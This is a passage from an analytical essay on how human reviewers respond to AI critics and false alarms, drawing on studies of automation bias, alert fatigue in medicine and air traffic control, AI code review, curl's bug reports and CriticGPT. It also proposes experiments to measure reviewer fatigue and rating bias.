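In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems by using real false alarms from a commercial product. The product marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the product's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the product had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The table shows how often radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at those spots.

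| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (under a year in brain imaging) | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Only the change among inexperienced radiologists was statistically significant. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings with AI, up from 9 without it. In most cases where a rating rose, the radiologist had been certain without AI that the artery was normal, so the false alarms affected more than borderline cases. But some of the change was only a loss of certainty, since a radiologist who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still thought the artery was normal.

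With the same product, the inexperienced radiologists found all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. Any judgment of the harm from false alarms has to count such gains too. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up the AI's findings even when they doubted them, which fits Bernstein and colleagues' explanation.

### When a false objection gets through

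These experiments suggest that knowledge of the subject gives the best protection. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study ignored almost all the false marks. Those in the mammography study resisted wrong suggestions better than their less experienced colleagues did, but still followed many. In the mammography study, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust in the AI. They also gave ratings on a scale with several levels, which may leave more room for doubt than deciding whether an aneurysm is present.

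Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When an AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors' decisions were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants' 75.5% of the time. Both groups did better on those questions without an AI suggestion. When the AI gave written reasoning alone, the difference between the groups was not significant. But when it combined the reasoning with inline highlighting, the lay participants again followed wrong suggestions significantly more often than the tutors did. It is therefore unclear whether written reasoning weakens the advantage of expertise.

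Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe a simple strategy people may use with AI advice, which is to answer a question themselves if they know the answer and defer to the model otherwise. They arrived at it by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot (4.5 on average) than people who ended with a wrong one (5.6), and those who exchanged none did best. If cross-examining the chatbot had exposed its mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to go better. The pattern could also arise because people talk for longer about harder questions. But the strategy would be enough to produce the reported gains without anyone catching the chatbot in an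 error.

Suppose a reviewer rejects false objections on familiar matters and accepts all the others. If 60 of 100 objections are correct and she can judge half of them, she keeps all 60 correct ones and 20 of the 40 false ones, so 75% of the objections she keeps are correct. If she can judge only a tenth of them, she keeps 36 false ones and the share falls to 63%, hardly better than the 60% she would get by accepting everything. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT may have done something like this, since they filtered out some false alarms but not all, and McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library. The strategy becomes less effective as AI systems take on tasks that their reviewers understand poorly.

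More time to check does not necessarily help. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. After researching each question online for about 20 minutes, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, but this brought no overall improvement. Participants chose the right answer 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done about as well by agreeing with it every time.

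Participants' research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But several wrote that they had trusted the AI because they had found nothing that contradicted it. Vague false objections invite the same reasoning. For example, a reviewer could search for an hour and find nothing to rule out CriticGPT's warning about unnamed vulnerabilities. Recchia and colleagues studied answers rather than objections, so it remains a guess that people treat the two alike. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise proposes that clinicians follow advice more readily when it is hard to check, but notes that nobody has tested this directly.

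Confident wording probably also makes people more likely to accept a false objection, though the evidence is indirect. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in true headlines clearly dropped when ChatGPT firmly called them false, but reported no such drop for the 13 true headlines ChatGPT said it was unsure about. The two sets of headlines differed, so wording may not fully explain the result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which tested fact-checking assistants at Google DeepMind, found that people relied too heavily on an AI that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did this less when the AI showed only search results and evidence.

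*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants answered two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of the options. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time in the fifth conversation, while one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so four bad arguments in a row had not made participants harder to persuade.

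Conversations persuaded people much more than simply being told which answer was correct. A written critique falls somewhere between the two, so a critic that can reply to the reviewer's doubts might get more false objections accepted than one that only leaves comments. Correct advice was more persuasive than false advice only when it came with arguments and participants had been very confident in their first answer.

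It's less clear whether people defer to AI in particular or to any adviser who sounds informed. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the models and the people wrote their own arguments, and the models may have argued better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that changed only whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. The review also covers a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in a model's suggestions still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

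Feedback helped in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. People who review AI answers seldom get such feedback, because their job is to make judgments that nobody has made yet. A company could provide some by mixing in answers whose faults it already knows and telling reviewers afterwards which objections were false.

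## Testing whether reviewers start to ignore the critic

Reviewers who find that a critic is often wrong may start to dismiss all its objections, including the true ones. Alarm researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and it can lead people to respond late to true alarms or not at all. A test has to measure how reviewers respond to true alarms, since dismissing a false one is correct.

### False alarms in the laboratory

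Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a ball from drifting to the edge of a box. They also watched a gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read, so checking it took thought. The value left the safe range in half of the 80 trials, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

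Some students had no help with the gauge, and the others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The aid was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
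| Failures the aid missed | none | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| True alarms that students agreed with | n/a | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms that students agreed with | n/a | n/a | 35% | n/a |
| Time to report a failure (with an aid, after true alarms only) | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The detection score, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, however ready they are to press the key in general:

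d′ = z(share of failures reported) − z(share of normal readings reported as failures)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who presses the key at random scores 0.

Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to true alarms as students with a perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were double-checking the gauge before answering. But the students didn't ignore the aid, since they still agreed with 93% of its true alarms.

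The students also checked the alarms poorly. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms, or about 11 of the 32, but rejected only about 3 of the 40 true ones. An unaided student with a d′ of 3.03 who made both kinds of error equally often would report about 93% of failures and wrongly report about 7% of normal readings. So most of the drop in d′ from 3.03 to 2.04 probably came from believing false alarms rather than from missing failures. These students distrusted the aid enough to slow down but still accepted about a third of its false alarms, so a slow response to an objection is weak evidence that the reviewer will judge it well.

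The false alarms also affected what students did when the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Instead, they controlled the ball worse during silent periods than students with a perfect aid did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Wiczorek and colleagues found something similar with red and green cues. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, without considering which kind of error it makes. But these students also heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 from the perfect aid, and the researchers acknowledge that the interruptions may have contributed to their worse control of the ball.

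More false alarms do not always make people less accurate. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer while watching for other aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the basic alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In another, a more sensitive version caught 42 of 46 and gave 16 false alarms. The pilots with the more sensitive alert complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Their extra false alarms came with fewer missed conflicts, whereas those in Dixon and colleagues' experiment came with no benefit, and the students there could already read the gauge well without help.

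### Air traffic controllers and real alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) later looked for the cry-wolf effect in real air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, they analysed radar tracks around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false. The rate was similar in the laboratory experiment, where 44% of the alarms from the aid with false alarms were false.

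The controllers showed no cry-wolf effect. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%, and controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at these centres responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by the same team on a similar sample, adds that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at centres with more false alerts.

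The most likely explanation is that controllers were already watching the aircraft and didn't depend on the alert to notice a problem. Wickens and colleagues found that they often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found the same habit in a larger study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers acted on, they acted before the alert. Controllers handling aircraft between airports made no response to 62% of the alerts, yet none of these cases led to an operational error. A researcher who saw only the 62% figure might have concluded that controllers were ignoring the alerts.

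Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, nearly twice the share that Wickens and colleagues called false. The figures differ mainly because a nuisance alert can be correct by the software's rules but useless to a controller who has already dealt with the problem. Similarly, a critic's objection can be true but already known to the reviewer. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but their data do not show that this happened.

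Other differences may matter too. Controllers are trained professionals with lives at stake, while the students had a hard-to-read gauge and about an hour of practice and testing. The field studies also compared centres that may have differed in other ways, and none of the centres had very few false alerts. The studies also don't show what happens when nearly all alerts are false. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and found that 313 were false.

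A reviewer who studies an answer before reading the critique is more like the controller, while one who reads the critique first, on a subject that is hard to check, is more like the student with the gauge. If the comparison holds, false objections should harm attention less when reviewers form their own view first. An experiment with a critic could test this by changing only the order in which reviewers see the answer and the objections.

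### Too many alerts or too much repetition

People may stop responding to alerts because they receive more information than they can sort through, so useless alerts crowd out useful ones. Removing the useless alerts should help with this overload. People may also become desensitised, responding less and less to an alert as they get used to it. Changing or retiring old alerts should help with that.

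*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. From 2010 to mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. The reminders are more informative than the drug warnings, because clinicians accepted less than 1% of the warnings and that rate had little room to fall.

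The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits over the year did not accept fewer reminders.

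The 30% drop is large enough to cancel the benefit of sending another reminder. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, a clinician who accepts 19.4% of them accepts about 0.62 per visit. With one more reminder, the model predicts an acceptance rate of 13.6%, or about 0.57 of 4.2 reminders. Clinicians may have had time to act on only a certain number of reminders per visit, however many they received. If reviewers work the same way, they will not accept more objections when a critic lists more, and they may accept added nitpicks in place of serious faults.

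To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they appeared. If clinicians had become desensitised, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed that pattern, and clinicians probably accepted it less later in the season because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

This is not strong evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped paying close attention before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

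The result for repeated alerts is also hard to attribute to one cause. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as uninformative alerts that add to overload, but clinicians might also ignore a repeat because they are used to it or have already made a decision. Clinicians overrode 88% of later reminders about a patient when they had overridden the first, and 52% when they had accepted it. A clinician who had a good reason to override the first reminder may still have that reason when the later ones appear. The same problem would arise with reviewers if a critic repeated a rejected objection after every revision.

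Nobody checked which alerts in the study were right, so the lower acceptance rates don't show how many useful alerts clinicians missed. The study also compared different clinicians, whose patients differed. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but not for everything that might make a reminder unsuitable.

Interviews can reveal reasons that records leave out. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some of their accounts suggest desensitisation, unlike the results for the six reminders in New York. One doctor said that after an alert had appeared 20 times in a day, people stopped noticing it whatever its colour or typeface. But the doctors complained of irrelevant alerts, repetition and several alerts arriving at once, and seldom blamed the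 total number alone. These complaints fit the overload explanation.

Newton and colleagues found that doctors experienced alert fatigue in several ways. Sometimes they failed to notice an alert, sometimes they recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it unread, and sometimes the effort of understanding it wore them out. Doctors often did not think of the quick dismissals as fatigue, and some of the alerts they dismissed quickly had still been useful prompts. The researchers therefore argue that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue. Doctors may dismiss an alert quickly out of habit or expertise, and they may take longer over one because they are thinking carefully or because they are confused.

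Some doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching their colleagues. A new reviewer could pick up the same habit from their team before seeing any false objections from the critic.

### How programmers treat AI comments

Programmers have now worked with AI critics long enough to form habits. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Almost all (93%) had seen an automated reviewer comment on code they were reviewing.

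Few said they had tuned these comments out. Asked how they responded to AI comments on code they were reviewing, 89% said that they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Only 4% said that they mostly ignored them, although 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. They kept checking despite many complaints:

| Problem with AI review | Respondents who met it at least half the time |
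|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

The 4% may be too low. People may not like to admit that they ignore comments, or may not realise that they do. A developer who looks closely at some comments and skips the rest could also truthfully report checking them. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who had lost interest in AI review may have been less likely to answer. Respondents also described others as less attentive than themselves, with 45% saying that at least half the time, code authors did not engage with AI comments. Some of those authors may have read the comments and decided that no reply was necessary.

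One developer who was interviewed described a cry-wolf effect, saying that the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. If so, people could keep ignoring a critic because of its early mistakes, even after it improves. Another developer let an AI reviewer post comments by itself until colleagues complained about how much it wrote. He now runs it privately and sorts through its comments before posting any.

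Of the developers who had reviewed code before AI tools became common, 56% now found code review more draining and 53% had less patience and focus for it. Newman and colleagues trace this mostly to AI helping authors produce more and larger changes than reviewers can keep up with, rather than to false objections. AI review didn't clearly relieve the pressure. Developers who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most code waiting for review were the most likely to try it.

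### False reports and too many true ones

In the first half of 2026, the open-source project curl went from receiving too many false reports to receiving too many good ones. Its program transfers data and is part of billions of phones, cars and other devices. The project had paid people who reported security flaws since 2019. In January 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would end, to cut down on what he called "terror reporting". The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), AI-generated reports had pushed the share that curl could confirm below 5%.

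The maintainers kept checking reports until the work became too much, then stopped paying for them but still accepted them. This was not the cry-wolf effect, because the maintainers had not gradually started ignoring reports. People had also chosen to submit the AI's findings, often in the hope of payment, so the low success rate reflects their incentives as well as the models' accuracy.

By April, the false reports had nearly disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the surge in false reports. Many of the other reports described real bugs that were not security flaws. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. A period that brought 100 reports in 2025, with fewer than 5 real vulnerabilities among them at the worst point, would now bring about 200 reports and 30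 real vulnerabilities.

Better reports made more work for the maintainers, because a true report needs a patch, a search for when the flaw appeared, and a public advisory, while a false one takes time to refute. In May, Stenberg told curl's followers by email that the project had received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it once received in two months. In *The pressure* (2026), he describes spending almost all his days on these reports and worrying about his colleagues' health.

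The maintainers then stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relief within days and went back to features and documentation they had neglected. He ignored the one report that reached his private email. Since nearly all reports had stopped, both true and false, the relief doesn't show which kind had tired them more. In the autumn, one report revealed a flaw serious enough for curl to bring its next release forward by weeks, and a team that had learned to ignore reports might have missed it.

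Anthropic's Project Glasswing has put the maintainers of many other projects under similar pressure. The company used its Mythos model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. According to Anthropic's figures on longform.social, the model found 6,202 that it rated serious. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, across 113 projects.

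We can't assume that the unfixed findings are all false alarms or all real. By Anthropic's account, outside security firms assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 90.6% of those as real. But VulnCheck doubts Anthropic's reported accuracy because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also cites five Mythos findings in curl, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. We can't tell from the small number of fixes alone whether maintainers distrusted the reports or hadn't had time for them.

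More accurate objections should help if reviewers are ignoring a critic because it is so often wrong. They may not help if reviewers believe the objections but can't keep up. In that case, reviewers need fewer objections at a time, more colleagues, or help with the work that follows a true objection.

### Measuring fatigue with a critic

The most direct test is whether reviewers respond less to true objections over time. An experimenter can use answers with known faults and spread true and false objections through several weeks of work, in random order so that the later ones are no harder to judge. A comparison group should work for the same length of time with a critic that makes few mistakes. If both groups get worse at the same rate, the cause is probably tiredness rather than false alarms.

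The experimenter should track responses to false objections as well. Suppose that reviewers start out accepting 85% of true objections and 30% of false ones. The later figures in this table are invented, but they show how different changes would look:

| | True objections accepted | False objections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Later: more sceptical | 65% | 12% | 1.6 |
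| Later: dismissing almost everything | 20% | 15% | 0.2 |
| Later: accepting almost everything | 95% | 90% | 0.4 |

Reviewers who become more sceptical accept fewer true objections, but they can still tell true from false as well as before. They have raised their standard of proof, which may be sensible if the critic is often wrong. Reviewers who dismiss almost every objection, or accept almost every one, have nearly stopped distinguishing between them. Fatigue could produce either pattern, because agreeing with the critic can be as quick as dismissing it. Small samples won't reveal these changes reliably. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 73 true objections in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 65% in the share that reviewers accept. It needs more if the same few reviewers supply all the responses.

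To separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of the total number of alarms, an experimenter has to vary the two independently. Dixon and colleagues could not do this, because their aid with false alarms also gave more alarms in total. In a test of a critic, one group of reviewers could see four true objections per answer, another four true and four false, and a third eight true. False objections are the likely cause if only the group that sees them starts to neglect true ones, while the number of objections is the likely cause if both groups with eight neglect true ones equally.

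Reading time helps explain a change in accuracy. The review software can record how long each objection stays on the screen and whether the reviewer opens the passage it refers to. Comparisons should use objections of similar length, since long ones take longer to read. If reviewers get faster but their d′ holds steady, they have probably learned to recognise the critic's usual mistakes. If their d′ also falls, they have probably stopped reading carefully. Newton and colleagues' advice to ask people about their experience also applies, since a reviewer may be able to say whether they dismissed an objection because it was obviously wrong or because they had already seen too many.

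Bulk dismissal is easier to spot. A reviewer who rejects six objections in four seconds, without opening any of the passages they refer to, has almost certainly not checked them. But some reviewers read the whole list first and then dismiss every objection together, so the software should start timing when the list appears, not at the first click. It should record bulk acceptance in the same way.

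In everyday use, a fall in the share of objections that lead to changes could mean that the critic has got worse, not the reviewers. A company can still record separately how long objections wait to be opened and how long reviewers then spend on them. Long waits followed by careful reading suggest a backlog. If reviewers open objections promptly but dismiss them within seconds, the company should have experts check a sample of the dismissed ones to see how many were true.

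## Testing whether critiques lower ratings unfairly

Reviewers tend to give an answer a lower rating after reading a critique of it. Saunders and colleagues measured this in their experiment on summaries. People listed as many faults in a summary as they could and rated it from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Some of them also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, and could copy any of them with a click. These are the results for summaries that a model had written:

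| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Most of the extra faults were minor, although people also found additional major and critical ones. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

The drop of 0.7 points is large for minor faults. If only the additional 24% of summaries had lost points, they would have needed to lose about 2.9 each. So people probably also gave lower ratings to summaries they would have criticised anyway. The rating form may have contributed to the drop. When the same pool of labellers produced training data, they had to write at least one criticism of any answer they rated below 7. If the experiment used the same rule, a ready-made critique would have made it easier to give a lower rating.

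We can't tell whether a lower rating is a correction or a distortion without knowing what rating the answer deserved. The critiques lowered the average rating of these summaries from 5.6 to 4.9, which corrected an error of 0.7 points if the summaries deserved 4.9 but introduced one if they deserved 5.6.

Saunders and colleagues partly checked this for the summaries with a deliberate flaw by having the people who wrote them judge whether each criticism was valid. These writers accepted 73% of the criticisms that people made alone and 71% of those that people made with the model's help. But people with help made more criticisms, so invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary (my calculation from the reported averages), while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The critiques therefore seem to have produced both fair and unfair criticism, and the experiment doesn't show how much each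 lowered the ratings.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if they all lack the same information. In an earlier attempt, Saunders and colleagues had people compare answers, and treated the combined judgment of five people who saw no critiques as the truth. If all five missed a fault, that standard would count a justified lower rating as an error.

### Answers first rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, choosing answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

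The fourfold difference in how often reviewers marked answers down could come entirely from how the answers were selected, rather than from the critiques. The first group contained only answers in which the critic had found a problem, while the replication did not select answers this way. Suppose that 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers are really poor, and that the critic objects to 25 of the 100 (an invented figure), including all 6 poor ones. Contractors who judged those 25 perfectly, without being swayed by the critiques, would mark down 6 of them, or 24%, compared with 6% of the full 100.

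The result is still useful for deciding which answers to recheck. A company that rechecks only the answers a critic objects to may find more bad ratings per hour of work. To measure the effect of reading a critique, the researchers would have had to take the answers the critic objected to and show the critique to a random half of the contractors. They would also have needed to know which answers were poor, since contractors who read a persuasive false objection might mark down a good answer.

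In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues did know the right answer. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly, probably because the critic could not find the bugs either. But a choice between two solutions can't show whether critiques lower ratings in general, because if both solutions look a point worse, the better one still looks better.

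### Scores with known errors

A more direct test is to show reviewers an AI's score that is known to be too low. Dong, Lin and Lee did this in *EduPanel* (2026) with a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and explains each score. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

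The researchers had secretly changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They later discarded changes that the experts could not have checked from the video, which left 26 planted errors. Seventeen were too critical and nine were too generous. (The paper calls the generous ones "false positives", so its "false negatives" are the ones that resemble a critic's false alarms.)

The experts caught 40% of the over-critical scores and 51% of the over-generous ones, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a catch. That difference could be due to chance, since there were so few errors of each kind. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also rejected 10% of the system's correct scores.

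Failing to catch an error did not usually change the experts' own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the system's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. It is less clear how often they moved towards the planted error. Dong and colleagues say this happened in 17% of the revised scores, which would be about 11 of the 312 scores. But they compare this figure with a percentage of all scores, revised or not. If it also refers to all scores, the number would be about 53.

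The experts may have been harder to sway because they had already watched and scored each video before reading the critique. A reviewer who reads the critique first has no earlier score to keep. Also, no group scored the videos twice without AI, so some revisions may have been second thoughts.

The system's unaltered scores seem to have helped the experts, whose average error on those items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the system's comments, which could favour the system. When Dong and colleagues used the experts' own first scores to set the standard instead, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

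A larger experiment tested whether people are less likely to correct a harsh grade if they think it came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five parts, each already marked right or wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave a grade.

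| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average error when the grade came from a "colleague" | Average error when it came from an "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For the harsh grade, the error was 22% larger with the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference.

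Teachers in both groups corrected about half of the three-point gap between the harsh suggested grade and the fair one. The AI label increased the remaining error only slightly. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. It also doesn't show that AI graders push marks down overall, because teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the AI was lenient than when it was harsh.

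An AI grader can be too harsh or too generous, but a critic that only lists faults can't give undeserved praise, so its false objections can only lower ratings. A critic that also presents evidence in the answer's favour could raise them too.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI's perceived ability accounts for most of the label's effect on the harsh grade. But they report that teachers thought the supposed colleague was more able than the AI in both situations, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. Teachers answered these questions after grading, so they may have been justifying their grades.

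The effect appeared in teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not clearly in other teachers. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Still, they give no reason to expect people who are comfortable with AI to be better at resisting its harsh judgments.

The task was in one way easier than reviewing a typical AI answer, because teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct parts, and the AI gave no reasons for its grade. A detailed objection to a long answer is harder to check and may be more persuasive, so it could affect ratings more. But written reasons also give a reviewer something to refute, which could reduce the effect.

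### Ratings in peer review

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of AI critiques at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received an AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores. In 13.8% of survey responses, committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and in 55.6% they disagreed. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues.

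These survey answers don't rule out an effect on ratings. People may not notice that a list of faults has influenced them, and those who responded may differ from those who didn't. Every paper in the trial had an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

AI critiques could also make ratings more alike without lowering them much. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), four researchers rated a paper using the same AI critique, and could also consult the paper itself. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who did not use that critique, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four researchers' average was half a point lower, but they disagreed much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique drew everyone towards a borderline rating.

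One paper isn't enough to establish that, and nobody knows what rating it deserved. But if critiques do pull ratings towards the middle, good answers will lose points and bad ones will gain them, and the average may barely change. Higher agreement between reviewers would then be a poor sign of accuracy. The experts in the EduPanel experiment also agreed more after all seeing the same AI scores.

### How much an objection should lower a rating

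An objection that the reviewer hasn't checked should lower a rating only as far as it makes a fault more likely. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. With *r* and *f* again as the shares of faulty and sound answers that the critic flags:

odds of a fault after an objection = odds before × (*r* / *f*)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is faulty, which gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The critic objects to 98% of faulty answers and 90% of sound ones. An objection should therefore multiply the odds by 98/90, or 1.09, which raises her estimate only to 32%. If she wrongly assumes that objections are four times as likely for faulty answers as for sound ones, her estimate rises to 63%.

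Suppose also that a sound answer deserves a 6 and a faulty one deserves a 3, and that the reviewer gives a rating between the two, which is lower the more she suspects a fault.

| | Suspicion of a fault | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the critique | 30% | 5.1 |
| After an objection, weighed correctly | 32% | 5.0 |
| After an objection, treated as four times likelier for faulty answers | 63% | 4.1 |
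| After the critic finds nothing, weighed correctly | 8% | 5.8 |

The critic's silence is much more informative than its objections, but it is silent on fewer than 8% of answers.

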